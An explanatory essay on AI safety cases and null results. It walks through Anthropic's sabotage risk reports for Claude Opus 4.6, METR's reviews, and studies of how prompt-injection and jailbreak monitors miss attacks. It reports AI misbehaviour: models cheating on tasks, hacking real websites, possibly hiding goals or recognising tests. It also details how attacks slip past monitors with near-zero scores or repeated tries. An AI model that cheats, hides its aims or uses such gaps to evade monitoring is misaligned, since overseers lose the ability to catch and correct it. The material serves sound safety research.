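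Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, is a real example. The company wanted to show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of *sabotage*, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of future models. The argument rests on four claims:

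1. Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the people looking.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while the safeguards are in place.

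Anthropic writes that none of the first three claims is enough on its own to rule out dangerous goals. Likelihood ratios help explain why, since the first claim is about the starting odds, the second is that a search found nothing, and the third is about how often the search would miss such goals. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 2% chance of having dangerous goals. If the search would miss them half the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 1%. With a 5% miss rate, it falls to about 0.1%.

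Even the claim about starting odds depends on null results. Anthropic had released earlier models widely without seeing warning signs of dangerous goals. It also gave Claude Opus 4.5 details of every environment in which Opus 4.6 had practised tasks during training, and asked how likely each was to encourage the model to seek power or pursue sweeping goals in the outside world. No environment scored above 18 out of 100. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, so Anthropic did a basic human check of those. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

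Anthropic also discusses the defeater that a model could have dangerous goals but behave well for months after release because it has decided it can't risk getting caught. Anthropic thinks current models are very unlikely to end up like this without earlier failures that would give a warning. It adds that its argument from experience can't show that all future models will be safe, because the argument only works for a model similar to its predecessor and not dramatically more capable.

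### An inability argument, step by step

The simplest kind of safety case is an *inability argument*, which claims that the model can't do the harm even if it or its users try. If this is right, the developer doesn't have to show that the model has good goals or that the safeguards work.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually build a safety case. They list the ways a model could cause harm, design easier *proxy tasks* that test for the necessary skills, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it can't do the dangerous task either. This inference holds only if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy tasks. A model that finds another way to cause the harm could fail every proxy task and still be dangerous.

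Anthropic used an inability argument in its February 2026 *Risk Report* to claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model that can do an AI company's research could speed up progress so much that people can no longer manage the risks. The table breaks the argument into steps.

| Step | Support | Does it rest on a null result? |
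|---|---|---|
| AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields | Anthropic's judgement | No, it is an assumption |
| The risk is low as long as models can't fully automate research | Anthropic's judgement | No, it is an assumption |
| A model that could fully automate research could replace an entry-level researcher | An entry-level job is part of the work | No, it follows from the definition |
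| Opus 4.6 can't replace an entry-level researcher | A staff survey, and real tasks that the model failed | Yes |
| Better tools wouldn't change this within three months | Forecasts by the same staff | Yes, nobody had yet built tools that were good enough |
| Opus 4.6 isn't hiding its ability | Anthropic found no evidence of goals that would give it a reason to | Yes |

Every step about Opus 4.6 itself relies on a search that found nothing. The two assumptions connect the model's abilities to a catastrophe, so testing the model more thoroughly wouldn't help justify them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) challenges both. METR thinks AI research probably does give early warning of automation elsewhere, but wants an explicit argument for this. It also points out that a model could make AI progress dramatically faster without full automation,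 by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Leading AI developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that would make it dangerous without those safeguards. Many test results are inconclusive. In one of Anthropic's virology tests, for instance, a score below 50% rules the ability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between means more testing is needed.

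A developer's policy on inconclusive results determines who bears the burden of proof. If the developer adds safeguards only after confirming a danger, a poor test makes release easier. Requiring safeguards unless the danger has been ruled out means that a poor test makes release harder, which gives the developer a reason to build better tests.

Anthropic followed the second approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The danger was that the model might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the release states that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", referring to the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It ruled out the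 need for ASL-4 safeguards, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Once a developer can't rule out that its model could help someone get weapons capable of causing a catastrophe, it has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it couldn't confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe. It aimed to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone get such weapons and put significant obstacles in the way. In a public red-teaming challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got through all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed version used smaller classifiers and might be less robust.

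A safety case also has to show that the safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Even good red-teaming results would be no evidence about those conversations, because the classifiers never checked them.

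OpenAI used similar wording in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI expanded its safety testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

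After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the danger was present. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding before acting, it would have spent another 25 days working on a critically capable model without the stricter security.

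Google DeepMind's policy defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but not the level itself. This is more informative than "not reached" alone because it shows that the margin is small.

### The survey of 16 staff

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic set the threshold at "the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The model scored 0.61 on a suite where any score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. In another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about 40 hours to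 achieve a 300-fold speed-up.

These scores didn't show that the ability was present either. Anthropic had designed the tests so that a model that failed them couldn't be a competent researcher, but a model that passes might still be unable to handle weeks of open-ended work, so a pass doesn't show whether it has the ability.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five with the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the result as 0 out of 16.

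Anthropic had a reason to follow up, since several of the five had given answers that were hard to reconcile. Some had also said the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can only lower the count, because it can correct false alarms but not uncover misses. Even if all the first answers had been negative, 0 out of 16 would be weak evidence, since by the rule of three it is compatible with up to about 19% of similar staff believing that the model could do the job.

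Anthropic acknowledged much of this. It called its case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also wrote the sabotage report to meet the standard its policy would apply if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. That standard calls for an *affirmative case*, in which the company identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised such reports for its more capable models so that compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult judgement about their abilities.

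### METR's two reviews

METR reviewed both arguments. In each review it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found significant problems with the reasoning.

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Its first major objection was that Anthropic's search for dangerous goals might not be sensitive enough, because the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the search had missed. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked both models in exactly the same way. The cheating suggested to METR that other misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed, even though cheating on a software task is very different from plotting a catastrophe. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6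 couldn't hide dangerous goals.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had given very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. The main evidence was the same staff survey. Anthropic had written the sabotage report partly to avoid relying on a subjective judgement of the model's abilities, but part of the report's argument still depended on that judgement.

In its review of the argument about automated research, METR pointed out that the survey's most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% without changing the result. The survey was introduced to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to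 see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards underrating the model.

In the original version of this review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR judged Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. It still agreed with that conclusion, largely because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of reports, which is another null result and wasn't available to Anthropic when it decided to release the model.

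### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic splits the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It argues that the expected harm from each is low, but is less confident about the third, which testers could easily miss. It thinks the argument probably still supports a risk rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A developer that has to argue for safety should report a higher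 risk when its evidence gets weaker, even if its tests haven't found a more dangerous model.

Much of the case depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting and reasoning covertly. Anthropic concedes that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but finds much of the remaining argument weaker than expected, and leans towards calling the risk "medium". Anthropic also argues that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Each unnoticed incident is a reason to give less weight to a lack of alerts from the monitoring.

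Anthropic's threshold for automated research was now based on the pace of AI progress. It treats a doubling of that pace through automation as a possible early warning of much faster acceleration, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged the pace hadn't doubled. In a new test, models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Its best internal model, Model 2, succeeded on 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Models can still fail this test, unlike the saturated ones. Even so, Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

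### What the law asks developers to show

The companies wrote these policies and can change them. European and Californian rules now add some outside requirements, although neither sets a maximum level of risk.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to justify in detail why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, include a safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The result is close to a safety case that lists its main defeaters.

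California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release summaries of their risk assessments with new frontier models. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks. A developer with a fairly weak safety argument could still comply if it followed its own framework and described the evidence honestly.

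The table compares these rules with the companies' policies and with a stricter proposal by Barnett and Thiergart.

| Policy, law or proposal | What the developer has to show | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, as applied to Opus 4 | The model lacks the dangerous ability, or the stronger safeguards are in place | The stronger safeguards apply as a precaution |
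| OpenAI's policy, as applied to Astra | The same | Development slows, and testing and security increase |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Whether the model has reached a critical level | An alert threshold gives warning that the level is near |
| EU code of practice | The remaining risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The developer shouldn't go ahead unless it can justify the risks |
| California's SB 53 | It has published its framework and assessments and followed the framework | The law leaves this to the developer's framework |
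| Barnett and Thiergart's proposal | Its assumptions are sound, in the view of outside experts | Development stops |

### Assumptions that nobody can justify

Barnett and Thiergart object that safety cases built on testing often depend on assumptions that developers haven't stated. A null result supports a clean claim only if the testers have thought of every relevant threat, chosen valid proxy tasks and drawn out the model's full abilities. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defence isn't good enough. They think such a defence, like elicitation, is more feasible for human misuse than for a model acting on its own.

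Supporters of safety cases can accept most of this. The format is meant to expose assumptions, and Anthropic had to write down the idea that AI research gives early warning before METR could challenge it. Supporters are more likely to disagree about halting development, because an assumption without a rigorous justification may still be probable, and a developer can add safeguards in case it is wrong.

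This reply is weaker for threats missing from the list. Mowshowitz argues that showing eight known routes to disaster are unlikely is weak evidence about a ninth, because the developer could plan specifically for the eight. A better check would be to see how well the safeguards handle threats their designers hadn't considered.

### Evidence that shares a weakness

A safety case supported by several kinds of evidence can be weaker than it looks, because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. But if half of each check's misses happen because the model recognises tests of every kind, all three will miss it about 10% of the time.

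Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 has several connections like this. METR found that the arguments about three of the eight routes to sabotage were weaker because they relied on the same search for dangerous goals. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the training environments and graded many of the tests in which a model could overlook another copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, also used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software used to evaluate it.

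Anthropic raised this last problem but didn't think it was a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. That reply is somewhat circular, since the model had helped maintain the evaluation software. Results from outside testers are more useful because they don't depend on Anthropic's software. METR also recommends using several different language models for important reviews, having people check their verdicts, and setting aside some tests that developers never use to improve a model. These steps would make the evidence more independent, but a model that recognises every kind of test could still invalidate all of it.

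### Developers as judges of their own case

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case in 2006, when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. They relied on that long null result instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe.

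Anthropic chooses its own thresholds and tests, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. It can also change a threshold between models. One trial tested whether Opus 4.6 could help experts write instructions for making a virus. Anthropic had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful to cause concern. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors, but it would have affected the verdict on a model whose users averaged three.

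The usual remedy is outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered earlier models, appeared with one internal review and one by METR. For Opus 4.6, METR saw confidential material and got answers to more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but let METR publish both reviews, including the finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

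METR had no power over the release, though. Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, and METR's reviews followed in March and May. The reviews could still improve the written argument and influence how Anthropic assessed its next models.

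## What an unflagged input tells the operator

Safety cases often rely on monitors to catch what earlier tests missed, so it matters how strongly an unflagged input indicates safety. A score near zero may seem to be much better evidence of safety than one just below the threshold. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, use this idea in a tool that helps reviewers find false alarms. In their tests of monitors for AI agents, 39% to 58% of the alarms were for safe behaviour. They argue that because these monitors flag so much, the cases they pass with high confidence are reliable examples of safe behaviour.

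An operator can trust a low score only if attacks rarely get one. If attacks score near zero as often as harmless inputs do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a low score doesn't change the probability that the input is an attack.

### Attacks that score near zero

In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas tested this on three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the larger (86M) and smaller (22M) versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a clean data set, then kept that threshold for five test sets. The paper calls all five "shifts", although one is the clean data set and another contains only harmless prompts with suspicious-looking words.

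The other three contain jailbreaks and two kinds of instruction hidden in emails and tables. One kind adds harmful content, such as a scam, and the other hijacks the task, for example by making the model answer in another language. The table gives the miss rates and, in brackets, the likelihood ratio of a pass, calculated from the published figures.

| Kind of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
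|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection (clean data set) | 55% (0.55) | 53% (0.54) | 84% (0.85) |
| Hidden instruction, harmful content | 65% (1.08) | 22% (0.25) | 90% (0.92) |
| Hidden instruction, task hijack | 69% (1.15) | 69% (0.81) | 97% (0.99) |
| Jailbreak | 14% (0.14) | 1% (0.01) | 8% (0.10) |

When the larger Prompt-Guard-2 did not flag an input, the odds that the input was a jailbreak fell by a factor of about 80, but the odds that it was a hijack fell by only a fifth. When ProtectAI-v2 did not flag a document, the odds that it was a hijack rose slightly, because the detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents and only 31% of the hijacks.

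The operator can't use the scores to tell these situations apart. A detector's score p is its estimate of the probability that an input is an attack, and Biswas defines *severity* as the average of 1 − p over the attacks it missed. Two missed attacks that scored 0.001 and 0.003 give a severity of 0.998, while two that each scored 0.4 give 0.6. Miss rates ran from 0.01 to 0.97, but severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses.

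Part of this result comes from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so severity couldn't have been lower than 0.972 for any detector. Biswas found that the average score of missed attacks was between a thirtieth and a half of the threshold. Severity would be more informative for detectors with higher thresholds.

The attacks that the detectors missed also worked. Biswas gave the documents with hidden instructions to two small open models, which followed 41% and 43% of the instructions. Success rates did not clearly differ between missed and caught attacks.

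Operators sometimes send borderline inputs to a person or a stronger checker, but that wouldn't help much here because these attacks don't get borderline scores. When Biswas reset the thresholds using the harmless documents, the detectors still missed 68% to 100% of the 210 hidden instructions. These instructions all came from one collection, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Calibration on all inputs and on attacks

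A detector is well *calibrated* if about 20% of the inputs it scores at 0.2 are attacks, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure groups inputs by score and finds the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

On hidden instructions with harmful content, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a low calibration error of 0.06. On the attacks alone, the same scores gave an error of 0.91, because the average attack scored about 0.09 when the right answer was 1. The overall error was low because only 60 of the 838 inputs, or about 7%, were attacks, and the detector scored most of the other 778 correctly. 7% of 0.91 is roughly 0.06.

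Biswas proves more generally that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the ordinary calibration error. For example, ten misses in a million inputs add at most 0.00001, however confident the detector was.

The error on attacks alone can mislead too. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and a detector gives every input a score of 0.0001. The detector is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its error on attacks is 0.9999. But a detector with a large error on attacks can still be useful. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the attacks in the 0.91 example because its threshold was so low that it flagged even inputs scoring 0.01. Neither calibration figure is enough for an operator to judge a pass, which requires the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, for each kind of attack.

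### Requests that the model would answer

A monitor can catch most attacks and still prevent very little harm, because flagging a request changes little if the model would have refused it anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measures the catch rate on requests the model would answer.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a plain and a blunt version of each. Google's Gemma 4 answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once in eight attempts, compared with 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered at least one of the softer versions. For 86% of these requests, two AI graders both judged at least one of the answers harmful.

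Karne then tested seven monitors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Four read the text of the request. The other three read the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. Researchers call a small classifier that reads activations a *probe*. The first two columns of figures below are for the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Catch rate when the model refuses | Catch rate when the model answers | Passed, of the 344 requests answered only in softer wording |
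|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but this brought little benefit because the model would have answered only 12 of them without the guard. The guard caught six of those 12 and about 14 of the 340 indirect requests that the model would have answered.

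The model and the monitors fail on the same requests because both seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Qwen3Guard originally flagged 26% of the answered requests. When Karne changed its activations to resemble those for blunt wording, without changing the text, it flagged all of them. Adding a second monitor helped little. With the total false-positive rate held at 1%, no pair of monitors beat the best single monitor when a flag from either one counted.

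Retraining worked better. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its catch rate on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%. But it also flagged 9% of harmless requests containing alarming words, up from 0.4%.

Catching a request that the model would refuse can still be useful, since it may identify someone who will keep trying. But it doesn't show how many harmful answers the monitor prevents. That figure depends on both the monitor and the model, so the operator has to measure it again after replacing either. Karne's main results also held for a second model, but all the requests were single messages in English.

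### Surface cues and harmless look-alikes

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes often pick up superficial patterns, even though they read what the model has computed about a request as well as its words. Probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two benchmarks they hadn't seen. One probe missed every request in one of these benchmarks while flagging 10% of ordinary prompts, so in a mix of the two, a prompt it passed was slightly more likely to be harmful than one chosen at random.

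To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. Rewording the questions eliminated most of the false alarms. A program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which also suggests that high accuracy on such data doesn't require understanding harm.

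In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made the harmless examples harder to tell apart from harmful ones by pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. One of the 70 pairs, for example, covered spreading malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of the harmful ones.

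On the pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. One probe passed only one of 140 requests. That request was harmless, but a monitor that passes so little is no use to an operator. Other kinds of probe flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The probes did much better after training on matched pairs. For the three models that Schwarz tested this way, the average of the miss rate and false-positive rate fell to between 4% and 11%. The activations contained useful information that the probes hadn't picked up in their original training. But activations can't contain every relevant fact. For example, a monitor with access only to the request can't check whether someone really has permission to analyse a piece of malware.

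### Setting a threshold to limit misses

Operators usually choose a threshold to limit false alarms, which leaves the miss rate to chance. Schirmer and colleagues show how to limit misses instead. Their monitor flags low safety ratings, so a higher threshold catches more. The operator collects n unsafe examples, counts the number k that the monitor would miss at each threshold, and picks the lowest threshold for which:

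(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest miss rate the operator will accept. The added 1s allow for the next unsafe case. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe examples with no misses, or 999 with at most nine misses. A limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples.

This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the operator might have collected. A stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence. By the rule of three, a 1% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence requires about 300 examples with no misses.

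Both versions assume that later unsafe cases come from the same source as the examples. An attacker who tries something new breaks that assumption, and Biswas's results show how much miss rates can vary between kinds of attack. Schirmer and colleagues tested this method only on answers to maths problems, where the monitor had to catch wrong answers and nobody was trying to evade it. Tighter limits on misses also produced more false alarms.

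Statisticians can sometimes adapt guarantees of this type to new traffic by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble it most. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a related correction on four classifiers. For three of them, all the weights fell to the lowest allowed value, so the correction stopped using the data without warning. Leong got better results by first simplifying the classifiers' internal data, but confirmed this for only one kind of change in traffic.

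Even when the assumption holds, the operator needs the base rate to turn this limit into a claim that an input is clean. Suppose at most one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the monitor misses at most 1% of attacks but also flags half of all harmless inputs. Then at most about one passed input in 50,000 is an attack. If the monitor flagged almost no harmless inputs, the figure would be about one in 100,000, because twice as many harmless inputs would pass while the number of missed attacks stayed the same.

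### Twenty tries

People who want to get past a monitor don't have to stop after one attempt. If a monitor misses 10% of attacks, someone who makes 20 independent attempts gets at least one through 88% of the time:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

To bring this down to 5%, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.26%.

If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, the number of attempts needed to get one success follows a geometric distribution. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses this distribution to describe how many answers to the same prompt it takes to get an unsafe one. If each answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe, it takes ten on average. But the paper warns that a model's answers aren't always independent.

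According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections against that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With independent attempts at 4.7% each, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because some targets were much harder than others and repeated attempts on the hard ones kept failing. This helps the defender of a hard target, but an attacker will succeed against an easy target sooner than the average suggests. These figures are for the model's own safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to a monitor.

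An operator can reduce the risk by acting on flags. If the monitor with a 10% miss rate blocks an account at its first flag, the attacker gets something through only if the first attempt passes, which happens 10% of the time. But a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would also block 63% of ordinary users within 100 messages if its errors were independent. Attackers can also open new accounts.

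### Testing traffic in batches

An operator can check whether a whole batch of messages looks different from normal traffic, instead of judging messages one at a time. *Two-sample tests* do this by comparing the batch with a reference set. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies one to a model's activations. The test needs an attack-free reference set but no examples of attacks, so it could in principle detect a new kind of attack. In the paper's experiment, it detected jailbreaks significantly better than standard tests.

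The main difficulty is that harmless messages dilute the attacks. Leong's method makes it easy to see how much. It compares the last 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a reference set of the same size. For each score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares is too big.

If 1% of a batch is attacks, they can change this difference by at most 0.01, but two sets of 100 scores from identical traffic can easily differ by up to 0.19 by chance. By the standard formula for this test, each set would need about 37,000 scores for a difference of 0.01 to stand out. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, each set would need about 370 million. Attacks that score the same as harmless inputs, as many did in Biswas's tests, wouldn't change the difference at all.

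In an experiment with four classifiers, Leong's method detected 87% of the changes, after about 40 inputs on average with the smaller set. But the new traffic consisted mostly of harmful prompts, which is a far bigger change than a few attacks would cause. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on varied traffic, unless Leong reset the alarm level using similar traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, which can happen without the classifier becoming less accurate.

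A batch test that flags nothing is therefore good evidence that the batch doesn't contain many unusual messages, but it gives almost no evidence against a few attacks among thousands of ordinary messages.

### Sampling what passed

The most direct way to support the claim that unflagged inputs are clean is to check a random sample of them. If a sample of 3,000 contains no attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of attacks among all unflagged inputs. A limit of one in 100,000 requires a sample of about 300,000 with no attacks.

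When attacks are rare, checking a sample of passed inputs may add very little to what the operator already knows. In the earlier example of a million inputs, ten attacks got through among 989,911 passes. A sample of 3,000 passes would contain none of them 97% of the time. The resulting upper limit of 0.1% on the attack rate among passes would allow for 990 missed attacks, although the million inputs contained only 100 attacks.

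Operators can use their time better by checking suspicious items more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It samples from everything that users see and is more likely to pick items with a high risk score. To correct for this, the system counts an item with a one in ten chance of selection as ten items, and one with a one in 1,000 chance as 1,000. Every item has some chance of selection, even if its score is very low.

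Sampling high-scoring items more often works well when bad items tend to have high scores. Confident misses have some of the lowest scores, so they would rarely enter the sample, and finding even one could make the estimate jump. An operator worried about confident misses could use risk scores from a different kind of monitor, or ignore scores and sample at random.

The language model that Pinterest uses to label the sample also makes mistakes. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, about half of the items it marks don't break the rule. Someone therefore needs to check each marked item.

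The error rate among unflagged inputs is also easy to mistake for the false-negative rate, which is the share of bad inputs that were missed. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model searched posts for personal information about the owners of AI agents. Reviewers checked 361 of the posts it had not flagged and found such information in six. The paper reports this 1.7% as the false-negative rate, but it is the error rate among unflagged posts. If that rate held for all 34,987 unflagged posts, the model missed about 580 posts with personal information. If it had correctly flagged 1,000 others, its false-negative rate would be 37%.

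Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because software often helps them choose which documents to read for a court case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of unread documents that are relevant. Lawyers usually check a sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. An operator worried about attacks as rare as one in 10,000 inputs would need a much larger sample.

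Some legal teams stop reading once a sample contains no relevant documents. If it does contain some, they use it to retrain the software and then draw another sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes them more likely to stop on a lucky sample. The same could happen with a monitor. If 0.1% of the inputs it passes are attacks, a sample of 3,000 of them has a 5% chance of containing none. A team that draws ten such samples without improving the monitor has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no attacks.

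### What would settle the question

Biswas, Karne, Wang and Schwarz all used test collections, so their results don't show how often a message that passes in real use is an attack. To find out, an operator could randomly sample real passed messages at several score levels and have people label them, with access to the whole conversation and the model's answer. If attacks were much rarer among passes scoring near zero than among those just below the threshold, the operator could trust the lower scores more. If attacks were about equally common in both groups, the operator should treat all passes alike.

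Random samples will contain few attacks, so the operator would also need to plant known ones in a copy of the traffic, including kinds that weren't in the monitor's training data. Running the same attacks through the model without the monitor would show which of the attacks the monitor missed lead to harmful answers.

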